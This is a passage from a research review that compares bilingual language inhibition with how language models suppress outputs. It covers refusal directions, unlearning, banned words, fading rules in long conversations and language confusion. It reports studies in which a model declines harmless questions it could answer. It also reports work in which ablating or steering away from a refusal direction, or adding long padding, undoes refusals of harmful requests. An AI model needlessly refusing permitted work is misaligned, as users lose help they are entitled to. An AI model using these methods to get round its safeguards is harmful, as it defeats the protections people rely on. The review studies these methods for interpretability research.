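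This matters more for *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that fixing the chain of thought made it much easier to predict whether a model would refuse. One model usually refused if its chain of thought opened with a remark that someone was asking about a crime, but usually answered if it opened as though the model itself were trying to work out how to commit the crime. Removing a refusal direction made the four models they tested more compliant, though less reliably than in models without a chain of thought. It also typically reduced their performance on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal seems less separate from the rest of what these models do.

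### Unlearning

Unlearning, unlike a refusal, is meant to remove material from a model. It starts with material the model should forget and, usually, other material it should keep. Further training might then make the unwanted text less likely or disrupt the activations that lead to it, ideally while preserving everything else.

As with refusals, a lower rate of unwanted answers can't show that unlearning has succeeded. A model trained to forget the plot of a novel may only have learned to say "I don't know" whenever the title comes up. Training can hide knowledge without removing it, as it did in the models with secret words. Those models are an extreme case, though, because they had to keep the word to give hints, and unlearning doesn't require a model to keep anything.

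If a probe can still recover details of the plot that the prompt didn't supply, the model has probably kept that knowledge. Finding nothing doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the model may store it in a form that the probe can't detect or that this prompt doesn't activate. Trying other prompts and training the model further would be stronger tests.

### Which methods are inhibition

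Removing or capping a concept's own direction is inhibition in the strict sense, because it lowers the concept's activation but leaves the weights unchanged, so the concept can return at full strength. This shows how inhibition could work in a model, but researchers impose it, so it isn't evidence that models inhibit concepts on their own. Strengthening a different concept is competition. Inhibition and competition are hard to distinguish when a single direction runs between opposites, as the assistant axis roughly does, because moving towards one end means moving away from the other.

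An instruction not to use a word may work partly by inhibition. The model can still produce the word, since the word can return when the instruction is deleted. Zhou and colleagues also found that models somewhat lowered the negated concept as well as strengthening alternatives. Copy suppression shows that a model can learn to inhibit a word by itself. But McDougall and colleagues studied ordinary text, and a further experiment would have to show that models use similar attention heads to obey a ban.

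Unlearning is removal when it works. When it doesn't, the result could be inhibition or competition, and the training method alone won't reveal which.

Trained refusal looks mostly like competition. It strengthens a different response, which takes over in the opening words or during the chain of thought, and at least some of the withheld knowledge stays in the model. This conclusion could change, because these experiments mainly tracked the refusal and not the withheld answer. If refusal worked by inhibition, refusing to give a recipe would make the names of the ingredients less active than if the model had neither refused nor answered.

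## What the bilingual model predicts for language models, and how to test it

Green's model claims that speakers inhibit a language and divides that work among several parts, so we can check whether a language model has anything that does the same jobs. The comparison has to be limited to those jobs because, as *Schemas, tags and inhibition* explains, Green's 1998 paper was about how bilinguals control their store of words, not what that store is like.

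### Matching the parts

| In Green's model | In a language model | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, such as speaking English | An instruction in the prompt | Close |
| Supervisory attentional system | No known counterpart | Missing |
| Language task schema | An internal representation of the task, such as refusing | Loose |
| Language tag on a word | A feature that marks what to hold back, such as a harm direction | Loose |
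| Inhibition that grows with the competitor's activation | A component that lowers a word's score | Close for repeated words, unproven for bans and refusals |
| Inhibition that lingers and then lifts | No direct counterpart | Missing |

An instruction in a model's prompt plays roughly the same role as a bilingual speaker's goal, and researchers can delete the instruction to see what changes. Trained refusals fit this comparison less well, because no sentence in the prompt states the goal.

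Computer models of bilinguals suggest that a schema may be needed even where there is inhibition. Paap and colleagues note that Multilink, which simulates how people recognise and translate words, reproduced many classic results without any inhibitory connections. In *Reducing Noise from Competing Neighbours*, Van Geffen (2020) added connections through which active words lower the activation of other words. The model still couldn't reliably translate "room", which is also the Dutch word for cream. Both meanings became active, along with the Dutch and English words for each, and inhibition among the four words didn't settle which one the task called for. Van Geffen had to add a separate component for translation. Researchers who find a suppressing component in a language model should therefore also look for what determines which output it suppresses. The direction that Son and colleagues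 found in different kinds of refusal is a candidate, though nobody has shown that it competes with other tasks as Green's schemas do.

A language tag marks a single word, as when "perro" is tagged as Spanish, but the harm direction seems to apply to a whole request. *Minionese* describes work that extracted the harm direction from the request itself and the refusal direction from a token just after it. The harm direction could mark a request as one to refuse without marking each dangerous fact in the answer.

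The closest match for inhibition is the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues ran an idealised test in which the model was predicting one token and the head could attend to any token in the vocabulary. For about 96% of the vocabulary, the head attended most to the token being predicted, so it reliably finds the active competitor. They did not determine how strongly the head suppresses tokens in different contexts, so it remains unclear whether the suppression is proportional, as Green's model requires.

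### Where the analogy breaks

A person who finds a word hard to retrieve takes longer to say it. A standard language model sends every token through the same layers, however hard the choice is, so it has no reaction time. A switch cost would have to appear as more errors or a lower probability for the right word. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Task Interference* that changing the task partway through a conversation often made models perform worse on the new one, which is a rough equivalent. Models that write out a chain of thought can use more tokens on a hard question, which is closer to a reaction time, but the extra tokens also change the input for the rest of the response.

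Diffusion language models are an exception. They start with a rough version of the whole response and revise each position over many steps, so they have a kind of time course within a single word. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) measures how many consecutive steps a refusal signal stays active before the model commits to a word.

The analogy also fails from one word to the next. In Green's model, "perro" stays less active than usual for a while after the speaker suppresses it. A standard language model has no activation level for a word that drops and then recovers. It carries forward only the text and the stored activations of earlier tokens, which the model can use through attention but can't alter. Inhibition could outlast a token only through its effect on that text or those activations.

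If two prompts lead a model to write different texts, a later difference in its activations may just reflect those texts. To rule this out, Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, followed both prompts with the same human-written passage, so any remaining difference had to come from the prompts. This difference shrank as the passage went on. The paper's proof does not cover recurrent models, which pass a running summary from each token to the next and might support something closer to lingering inhibition.

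Bilinguals may do something similar to recomputing everything at each word. *On the Need for Theoretically Guided Approaches to Possible Bilingual Advantages* points out that if people inhibit individual words rather than a whole language, they have to reapply the inhibition at every point in the conversation. The paper argues that this probably doesn't work for natural speech, because people plan several words at once.

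### What "load" can mean

A language model has nothing that can be depleted the way the limited resource in Green's earlier account could. Attention resembles that resource in being limited, since each head's attention weights have to add up to one, but each head has the full amount again at the next token. Load in a model therefore has to refer to a property of the text.

One meaning is dilution. If an instruction is P tokens long and t tokens follow it, a head that attends equally to every token gives the instruction P/(P + t) of its attention. For a 50-token instruction, that is 5% after 950 more tokens and 0.5% after 9,950. Trained models don't spread their attention evenly, and Xiang found that the effect of a prompt faded more slowly than this. Each time the text became ten times longer, about 20% to 28% of the effect remained in the deeper layers of several small trained models, compared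 with the 10% that pure dilution would leave.

Added text can also directly make the forbidden output more likely. If the forbidden word is "knife", a page about butchers raises its probability more than a page about tax law does, even if both dilute the instruction equally. *Rhea* (2025) treats dilution, this sort of pollution, and attention drifting away from the instruction as separate problems that interact. In its example, a model told to begin every reply with the letter "o" does so in its first reply but not its second.

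The closest equivalent to the human experiments is to give the model a second task, such as keeping a running count while it obeys the ban. On the resource account, this should matter only if both tasks need the same attention heads or the same directions in activation space. A good experiment would therefore compare a second task that shares heads or directions with the ban to one that doesn't, keeping the number of added tokens the same.

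### Predictions for five conditions

| Condition | Inhibition | Competition | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting text | The output returns if the text weakens the suppressing process, even when the text is unrelated to it | It returns if the text supports it or weakens its rivals | It stays absent unless the text supplies it |
| Long context | It returns gradually, and repeating the instruction reverses this | It becomes more or less common, depending on what the added text favours | It stays absent at any length |
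| Another language | It returns if the process is weaker in that language, and its content becomes more active | It returns if its rivals are weaker in that language | It stays absent |
| New format | It returns if the format fails to start the process | It returns if the usual refusal fits the format badly | It stays absent |
| Further training | It returns after a little training, even on unrelated material | It returns as training strengthens it or weakens its rivals | It returns only if training teaches it, about as slowly as something new |

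The removal column is the easiest to refute, because one clear case of the knowledge returning is enough. But it assumes that a model stores each piece of knowledge once for all languages. If a model stores some facts separately for each language, training could remove a fact in English and leave it intact in Swahili.

The other two columns are much harder to tell apart, since both allow the output to return in every row. If an instruction suppressed a word by boosting its rivals, even unrelated text could help the word return by diluting the instruction. The kind of distracting text matters more than the amount, so the design by Mann and colleagues, which tests meaningful text, grammatical material and repetition separately, is more informative than simply adding words. A longer context may not always weaken suppression. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that some models refused more often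 once the context reached a certain length, and suggests that something other than safety training may have triggered those refusals.

### When a suppressed output is wanted again

The bilingual model also predicts that, if inhibition takes time to lift, strongly suppressing an output should make it harder to produce once it is wanted. People who think suppression builds up pressure to produce the output would expect it to appear as soon as the ban ends.

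Xiang's method could be adapted to test this. One conversation opens with a ban on mentioning knives and another with a ban on mentioning flowers. Both continue with the same text, which mentions neither. The user then lifts all bans and asks what people use to slice bread. If "knife" is less probable after the knife ban than after the flower ban, the ban's effect has outlasted the ban. Green's model also predicts a larger drop for words that needed more suppression, so the test should include some words that the language model was unlikely to say anyway.

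The ban mentions knives, which may make the word "knife" more likely later and hide a real after-effect. The model may also keep obeying the old ban because it is still in the text. Researchers can reduce both problems by blocking attention to the ban once the user has lifted it. Any remaining difference must have travelled through the stored activations of the text in between. Even then, a lingering boost to "saw" would lower the probability of "knife", so researchers would also have to track an unrelated word.

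Ordinary conversations can't replace this test, because a refusal normally stays in the text the model reads. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that refusing a large request made some models more willing to grant a smaller one right afterward and others less willing.

The three-language experiment that provides the best evidence of inhibition in people would be a stricter test. A model could answer questions in German, then Turkish, then German again, and researchers could compare the probability of the right German word in the last answer with its probability after English and then Turkish. A lower probability after recent German would count against a lingering boost, as people's slower return to a recently used language does.

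### Measuring release and non-engagement

A lapse is release if the process responded to a question earlier in the conversation and responds more weakly to the same question now. It is non-engagement if the process never responded to that question in the conversation. One could argue that every lapse is non-engagement, because a model computes every token afresh, but the distinction is still useful across a conversation.

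Researchers have to ask the same question at several points in the conversation, because a reactive process isn't triggered while the topic is tax law, and a low reading there doesn't mean it has weakened. Unlike psychologists testing a person, they can copy the conversation after each turn, ask the question in the copy and then discard the copy, so the original isn't affected.

The best measure of the suppressing signal tracks the suppression itself, such as the projection onto a refusal direction or the amount by which an attention head lowers a word's score. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) describes more general measures for every token, including the average attention to the prompt in the last layer and the distance between the current activations and those at the end of the prompt. These can show that something has changed, but a new topic would also change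 them. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that attention to the opening instructions falls sharply between turns and then levels off, so measurements should at least come from the same point in each turn. Xiang regards attention weights as misleading because trained models give a lot of attention to tokens that carry no information specific to the prompt.

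Timing within an answer also matters. *First Token Matters* (2026) examined how reasoning models begin their responses to harmful requests. In the late layers, words such as "Sorry" fell in the rankings and words such as "Okay" rose, including in responses that ended in refusal. A researcher who measured only the first token might conclude that the refusal process had never started. Defining in advance what counts as an active signal also helps. *Beyond Token Positions* requires the combined probability of refusal words to exceed a threshold based on harmless requests, which was about 0.6% in one model and 0.2% in another.

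Finally, a weaker reading along one refusal direction doesn't prove that suppression has weakened, since the model might be using another direction from the family *Minionese* mentions.

**The suppressed content.** A probe can estimate how active the forbidden concept is. If the concept is a single word, researchers can also track the word's score, but they need to compare it with the scores of at least two other words. Dahiya and Blondin checked whether the correct name gained on both the wrong name and a bystander, a third name that wasn't in the prompt, like "bowl" in the earlier example. For a refused recipe, the content would be the ingredients and steps, measured before the model has written any of them.

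**Restoring the signal.** If a weak signal caused the unwanted output, returning the signal to its usual strength should stop that output. This test easily gives a false positive. Adding a refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, though Son and colleagues found that the amount varies between model families. Adding enough of it would therefore reduce almost any output, regardless of what had made that output more common. Researchers should restore only what is missing and check that the model still answers harmless requests.

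These tests also need a placebo. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced a model's activations at the repeated name with activations from another prompt, the score of the correct name rose by 0.95 relative to the wrong one. Using random numbers of the same overall size instead raised it by 0.92, so nearly all of the effect came from disrupting the original activations. Xiang compared a boost in attention to the prompt with an equally strong boost to a stretch of later text. In the deepest layer reported, the exponent for how fast the prompt's effect faded fell from 0.65 to 0.48 with the real boost, but only to 0.63 with the placebo.

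The reverse test, switching off the suppressing component in a context where it normally works, can give a false negative. McDougall and colleagues describe backup heads that take over when researchers disable another head, so an output might stay suppressed even if the researchers switched off the right component.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tells a model never to say "knife". Users ask, "What does a baker use to slice a loaf? Answer in one word." The model answers "knife" 2% of the time in ordinary conversations and 30% of the time at the end of a twenty-turn interactive story about a bakery.

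The developer measures the suppressing signal on a scale where 1 is its average in ordinary conversations with the ban and 0 is its average without the ban. For the content, 1 is how active the concept of a knife is when users ask the question with no ban, and 0 is how active it is when they ask about something unrelated. With the ban in place, the content normally reads 0.4. The developer then asks the question in copies of the story after turn 1 and after turn 20. These hypothetical readings would point to different explanations:

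| Explanation | Signal at turns 1 and 20 | Content at turns 1 and 20 | "Knife" at turn 1 | "Knife" at turn 20 with the signal set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1.0, then 0.2 | 0.4, then 0.9 | 2% | About 2% |
| Non-engagement | 0.1, then 0.1 | 0.9, then 0.9 | 30% | About 2% |
| The story supports "knife" | 1.0, then 1.0 | 0.4, then 0.9 | 2% | 30% |
| Rival words have weakened | 1.0, then 1.0 | 0.4, then 0.4 | 2% | 30% |

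Restoring the signal works equally well for release and non-engagement, so only the readings from turn 1 distinguish them. In the last two rows, the signal never weakened, so there is nothing to restore. The developer would instead need to look at the story, which may have mentioned bread knives many times, or at whatever had been supporting "slicer" and "blade".

In a fifth possible pattern, the signal falls to 0.2 but the content stays at 0.4. Setting the signal back to 1 might still stop the model from saying "knife", but the signal would have been working by strengthening other words. That would be competition, even though the behaviour would look exactly like release. None of the patterns fits removal, unless the story itself supplied the word.

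Real results would probably be mixed. The comparison should use the logarithm of the odds, because a model adds up scores before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose the rate of "knife" rises from 2% to 30%, and restoring the signal lowers it to 10%. The rise multiplies the odds of "knife" by 21, which is equivalent to raising its score by about 3.0 relative to the alternatives. Restoring the signal lowers the score by about 1.35, so the lost signal accounts for 44% of the change, and the rest must have come from somewhere else. Using percentage points would overstate the signal's share as 71% (20 of 28 points).

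## Distracting text and long contexts

If an instruction holds a word back by inhibition, text between the instruction and the answer might weaken the inhibition and let the word return. Mann and colleagues ran the most direct test, looking for *ironic rebound*. The term comes from research in which people told not to think of a white bear thought of it more often.

### The white bear experiment

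Mann and colleagues used 5,000 prompts that each gave a topic, banned a word and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of added text. They measured the probability that the banned word would come right after this text. One prompt asked for text about farm animals, banned "sheep" and then mentioned cows and pigs. The added text was *semantic* (about the topic but without the banned word), *syntactic* (grammatical but with little content) or *repetition* (restating what the prompt already contained).

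The rebound score is the difference, in bits, between the word's probability after a given amount of text and its average probability after the longest texts. Each bit is a doubling of probability, and Mann and colleagues counted a positive score as rebound. The table gives each model's average score over all lengths, with negative scores counted as zero.

| Model | Semantic | Syntactic | Repetition |
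|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| LFM2-350M | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| BLOOM-560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| OPT-2.7B | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Mann and colleagues conclude that semantic text causes the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest. This holds on average, but semantic text had the highest score in only five of the nine models. GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no rebound with any kind of text. Size doesn't explain this, because GPT-NeoX-20B is about as large and had some of the highest scores.

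The paper's summary also describes rebound as growing with longer distractors, but its appendix shows rebound fading early. In every case with much rebound, the score fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the texts. The banned word was therefore most likely to appear soon after the ban. If added text released the word from inhibition, the word should have become more likely as the text went on.

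A second experiment measured how sharply each model distinguished neutral from negative statements about the same concept. Models that distinguished them more sharply tended to have longer-lasting rebound, but the correlation was about 0.44, which is weak evidence with nine models.

### Why the baseline matters

The rebound score must be close to zero for the longest texts because those texts are its baseline. Mann and colleagues chose them because they assumed that so much text would weaken the instruction and reveal the word's natural probability, but the experiment needed to test that assumption. The natural probability also changes as the text continues, since "sheep" is more likely just after a mention of farm animals than a thousand tokens later.

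Some hypothetical probabilities for the word "sheep" show how misleading the score can be:

| | Right after the instruction | After 1,024 more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| With the ban | 1 in 16 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Without the ban | 1 in 4 | 1 in 1,024 |

The top row alone gives a rebound of 6 bits, because the word is 64 times as likely at the start as at the end. But the ban is working, because it has cut the word's initial probability to a quarter of what it would have been.

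A better test compares each prompt with a matched neutral one that has the same topic and the same added text but no ban. The added text has the same effect on the word's probability in both prompts, so the difference between them comes from the instruction. Mann and colleagues created neutral prompts and defined a score based on them but reported no results for it. Because the ban itself names the word, researchers would also need a third prompt that mentions sheep without banning the word.

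The lack of a neutral comparison is a particular problem for GPT-OSS-20B. Its scores averaged 10.7 bits lower than BLOOM-560M's, which puts them well below zero, so GPT-OSS-20B was much more likely to produce the banned word after a long text than soon after the instruction. Mann and colleagues treat this model as an outlier, but its results look more like release than any other model's. However, the added text could also have made the word more likely by itself, without releasing any suppression.

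*Semantic Gravity Wells* compares the same question with and without a ban, but doesn't add distracting text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ban raised the banned word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model went on to say the word and in 13% of those where it didn't. Rebound therefore happens, but it doesn't explain most failures. The word's probability before the ban was a better predictor. The model said the word in 5% of samples when that probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%. Distracting text could therefore cause the model to say a banned word by making the word more likely to begin with, without weakening the suppression.

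### The heads behind the effect

Mann and colleagues also disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. Of the model's more than a thousand heads, 15 to 20 typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound effect. The heads that raised the banned word's score most were in layers 12 to 17, and those that lowered it most were in layers 8 to 13. The largest effects changed the score by about 4, which multiplies or divides the word's odds by about 55.

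Heads that lower a banned word's score could be carrying out inhibition, but only if the ban causes them to lower it. A head might also raise the score of "sheep" in any text about farms, with or without a ban. Finding out would require repeating the experiment without the ban. Mann and colleagues suggest that semantic text may activate the heads that raise the word and that repetition may strengthen the ones that lower it, but they didn't test this.

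*Semantic Gravity Wells* places the difference between success and failure much later, in the last six of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers. When the model failed, the parts of those layers that process tokens separately pushed harder towards the banned word, and attention pushed against it less. The two findings may be compatible, since disabling a head in a middle layer changes the input to every later layer.

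### Trained refusals in long contexts

Trained refusals don't depend on an instruction in the prompt, so added text can't weaken them by making such an instruction harder to find. *When Refusals Fail* tested these refusals by giving AI agents harmful tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's summary, but by half according to the main text. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate changed little until the model neared its maximum context length, when it refused more.

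With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast seems to have lost the ability to do the tasks at all, since its score on harmless tasks dropped to zero. If the padding had only weakened a process that was holding back the harmful actions, the model should have become better at carrying them out. Its result can look like release because a model that can't follow a request may also fail to refuse it.

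Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found a different kind of refusal that became more common as the text got longer. Models read part of an invented encyclopedia and then answered questions about it, some of which contained a false claim. For example, a question might give a star's width as 500,000 kilometres when the text gave it as 412,000, and the right response was to correct the number. Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined to answer these questions when the text was about 2,000 tokens long, but declined 89.6% of them at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's refusal rate rose from 15.4% at 2,000 tokens to 78.8% at 512,000. The models rarely accepted the false claim.

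The questions were harmless, and nobody had told the models to withhold answers. When Sonnet 5 failed to answer direct questions about the longest texts, it often said it had too little information, so these refusals probably reflect uncertainty. With 64,000 tokens of text, however, Haiku answered almost all direct questions correctly but declined 70.4% of those containing a false claim, so failure to find the fact doesn't fully explain the refusals. Haiku apparently withheld answers it could have given, and more text made it do so more often.

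This is evidence that long contexts don't always release suppressed outputs, but we can infer little from it about safety refusals. Joad and colleagues found that a model still refused many incomplete requests after they removed its safety direction. A long text could therefore make a model more hesitant about facts without affecting how it responds to dangerous requests.

### Refusal during long reasoning

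A reasoning model adds its own text between the request and the answer. To find out when such models settle on refusing, Yamaguchi and colleagues took requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. They cut off the model's chain of thought after each sentence and had it write the rest ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on a larger one's reasoning, the first few sentences usually settled the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome was settled more gradually.

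Written reasoning can also make a refusal harder to reverse. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refused and steered the model's activations away from refusal. Steering reversed 39% of the refusals when they kept the original chain of thought and 70% when they removed it.

They then gave the unsteered model chains of thought that it had written while steered. It complied with 48% of the requests, which suggests the written text can carry much of the effect of an earlier change in activations. Suppression could plausibly last this way in a system that computes each token afresh. However, the experiments covered only one model, and Yang and colleagues also mention earlier work in which a refusal signal weakened as reasoning grew longer.

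*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a more sudden loss. It uses a probe to estimate how strongly a model's activations point towards refusal at each stage of its reasoning. For most of the reasoning, models that did poorly on safety tests had probe scores about as high as those of safer models, but their scores dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. The safer models' scores dropped little or not at all, and some rose.

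This drop is the closest of the refusal results to release, because a strong signal weakened within a single response. But it happened at the transition from reasoning to answer, regardless of the reasoning's length, so length doesn't seem to be the cause. A probe also can't show that the signal was suppressing the harmful answer.

### Rules that fade over a conversation

Several studies in 2026 measured whether models keep following a rule as a conversation continues. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models investigate a software fault for up to 25 turns. At turn 2, the models read a policy on wording and format with three requirements and five prohibitions. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, but in only 20% at turn 25. It always included the required incident number.

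Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade while requirements persist. The detailed results, available for four of the models, support a narrower claim. These are the percentages of trials in which each model followed three of the rules at turn 5 and then at turn 25:

| Model | No bullet points | No code blocks | Required closing tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73, then 20 | 100, then 53 | 100, then 100 |
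| Nemotron 120B | 77, then 63 | 100, then 100 | 43, then 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60, then 10 | 100, then 93 | 47, then 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100, then 100 | 100, then 100 | 100, then 100 |

The ban on bullet points accounts for most of the decline. Models obeyed the other three prohibitions (on headings, first-person pronouns and the word "however") at least 87% of the time at turn 25. Qwen 3.5 also had trouble with one of the requirements, and Gemma 4 31B had no trouble with any rule.

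Gamage scored each model's reply to a request for a detailed incident report, and such a request invites bullet points. A model may also copy its earlier replies, so one list makes another more likely, while repeating the incident number in every reply helps the model keep including it. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this copying from a loss of attention to the policy.

In Mittal (2026), *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, prohibitions were among the rules least affected by extra work. Three models had to follow a formatting rule while completing a writing task, and most prompts added other work, such as answering trivia questions or solving maths problems. The extra work lowered compliance by about 1 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. With one maths problem added, compliance with rules against particular words did not fall in any model, and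 compliance with the rule against commas fell in only one, by 11 points. Compliance fell most for rules about how to end the response. DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance fell by 50 points when it had to end with a required phrase.

Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain. Mittal suggests that a ban on commas lasts because it applies at every token, whereas a closing phrase isn't due until long after the instruction. That doesn't explain why the ban on bullet points faded in Gamage's experiment, since it also applied throughout. A more likely explanation is that Mittal's models worked from a single prompt and had no earlier replies of their own to copy.

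This is also the closest of these experiments to giving a person a second task, and it provides little evidence that a second task releases a banned word.

### Is it release, dilution or loss of the instruction?

A model that breaks a rule late in a conversation can usually still state it. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) copied conversations at several points, then asked the model to give its next answer in one copy and to state the rule in the other. Across seven models, the model could still state the rule in 88.6% of the failures. Failures hardly increased with conversation length. On average, the models met both the rule and the current request 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell by 10 points.

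*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) found the same gap when users repeatedly asked models to make research proposals more novel or more elaborate. Models restated the original constraints with 97.3% accuracy, yet the share of these conversations that ended with a constraint stretched or broken ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. A stricter AI judge put the range at 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the lapses the first judge found were stretches, but human raters found outright violations in 36.6% of the revised proposals they checked, compared with 7.7% of those written in one go.

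Stating a rule is easier for a model than following it, because a question about the rule directs the model's attention to it. The results therefore rule out complete loss of the instruction, but the instruction may still have lost influence. *StateWise* (2026) supports this distinction, because its training method taught small models to track almost perfectly which constraints were in force without making them obey those constraints.

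Dilution would explain how a readable instruction can lose influence, because the instruction makes up a smaller share of the text as the text grows. Xiang found the best evidence that attention is part of the cause. Mildly boosting a model's attention to the instruction made the model follow it better, though the model also began repeating the instruction in its output. The models were small, with at most about 1.5 billion weights. Mittal's reminders may have worked similarly. Putting the rule under a prominent heading and adding a reminder at the end raised compliance to 90–100%, but those prompts also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do.

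Several results show that the content of added text matters as well as its amount, so dilution can't be the whole explanation. Gamage added about 10,000 tokens describing cloud-computing tools to some conversations. At turn 5, this lowered compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50% in Mistral Large 3 and from 60% to 10% in Qwen 3.5. In two other models, Gamage also tried neutral padding that was slightly longer than the tool descriptions. The padding produced only 38% of the descriptions' effect on rule-breaking in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. Gamage still attributes the fading compliance to diluted attention, but this control suggests that the text's content mattered more than its length.

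Kruthof's experiment had a similar control, in which the user just typed "Continue" each time, and six turns did little harm to the proposals. *SEQUOR* (2026) found that models followed constraints less well as conversations grew to 50 turns, but longer conversations also contain more requests and more of the model's own replies.

Changes in a model's general manner follow the same pattern. *The Assistant Axis* found that models moved away from their usual persona most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed stable in conversations about coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models and did find drift in long coding sessions, but some models drifted almost immediately, others only after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. If length were the problem, replacing the earlier conversation with a summary should have helped, but it did not reliably reverse the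 drift. However, the summary may have preserved whatever had changed the model's manner.

*Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift settles at a stable level and that reminders reduce it. This levelling off is at most weak evidence against dilution, because each new turn makes up a smaller fraction of the conversation as it grows.

Training also affects how quickly an instruction fades. *DIAL* (2026) presents a method for controlling how strongly a model follows an instruction. When the instruction appeared only in the first turn, the model's overall score fell to 0.75 by turn 10. Adding unrelated earlier turns to half of the training examples kept the score between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. Much of the fading may therefore come from training on short exchanges rather than from a fixed limit on attention.

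The best explanation for most of these lapses is that the model can still read the instruction, but the instruction has less influence on the next token, partly because of dilution and partly because the newer text favours something else. That is closer to competition than to a failure of inhibition. It also fits with *Unable to Forget* (2025), which tested how earlier information interferes with a model's recall of newer information. Accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the interference grew, and the paper argues that a model can't strengthen its attention on demand as a person can. If so, a model has no reserve of effort that a long conversation could use up.

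*StateWise* also offers a little evidence against lingering inhibition. After users withdrew a constraint, an untrained model still acted on it at a rate of 0.09 to 0.13, and the rate stayed about the same on every later turn. If inhibition were lifting with time, the rate should have declined.

The conversation studies don't rule out release for prohibitions such as the one on bullet points, because none of them looked inside the models for a suppressing process that weakened between early and late turns. Reminders worked, but that doesn't show whether release occurred, because repeating a ban should help whether the model was inhibiting the banned output or merely favouring another.

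## Changing the language

Language models write in dozens of languages, so the most literal test of the bilingual comparison is whether they inhibit the languages they aren't using. They sometimes use the wrong language, for instance by putting Chinese characters into a Hebrew sentence or answering a Korean question in English, which researchers call *language confusion*. Changing the language also tests other kinds of suppression, because a model may refuse a request or withhold a fact it was trained to forget in one language but not in another.

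### Slips into the wrong language

In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a translation test designed to provoke slips in leading models. Stray Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.67% from GPT-5-Chat and 5.07% from Qwen3-235B.

They then examined a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, at *confusion points*, where a token in a different language from the previous one was probable enough for the program to draw it. The wrong-language token was the most probable one 56.74% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. These figures cover only the moments when a slip was possible, but at those moments the model nearly always had a suitable word available. Blocking the wrong language was therefore enough to fix most slips. When Zhang and colleagues added a small network to Qwen3-30B-A3B to block the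 wrong language, the share of responses with stray Latin letters fell from 4.4% to 0.4%.

One cause of the slips is that scoring favors common languages. A model scores each token by multiplying its final activations by a fixed list of numbers for that token, entry by entry, and adding up the results. If the lists for two likely tokens point in equally suitable directions, the token with larger numbers scores higher. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens were in the top 5% of the vocabulary by the overall size of these numbers, compared with 0.14% of tokens from less common languages. In one example, the wrong-language tokens dropped out of the top ten after Zhang and colleagues corrected for size.

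This advantage resembles the higher resting activation of a bilingual speaker's dominant language, and it can cause slips without any failure of inhibition. It can't be the only cause, though, because models also confuse English and Chinese, whose tokens both tend to have large numbers.

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, used a refined version of the logit lens to list the ten leading tokens at each layer of Llama3-8B. English tokens led in the early and middle layers, even when the model went on to answer in the correct language, whether Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish or Chinese. In these successful answers, the correct language overtook English in the last few layers, while in the failures English stayed ahead.

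So the unused language is active inside the model, as it is in a bilingual speaker. But these results don't show whether the last layers suppress English or strengthen the output language, because English would lose its lead either way. Comparing English with a third language could distinguish the two. If English also fell relative to French while the model was writing Turkish, something would probably be acting on English itself.

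Nie and colleagues also found that the neurons that raised the probability of the wrong-language word were concentrated in the final layers. Setting 100 of them to zero raised the share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8%, averaged over 14 languages. The answers stayed fluent, and scores on two general tests fell by no more than 1.5 points. Switching off a few late neurons can therefore make a model that would have answered in English answer coherently in another language.

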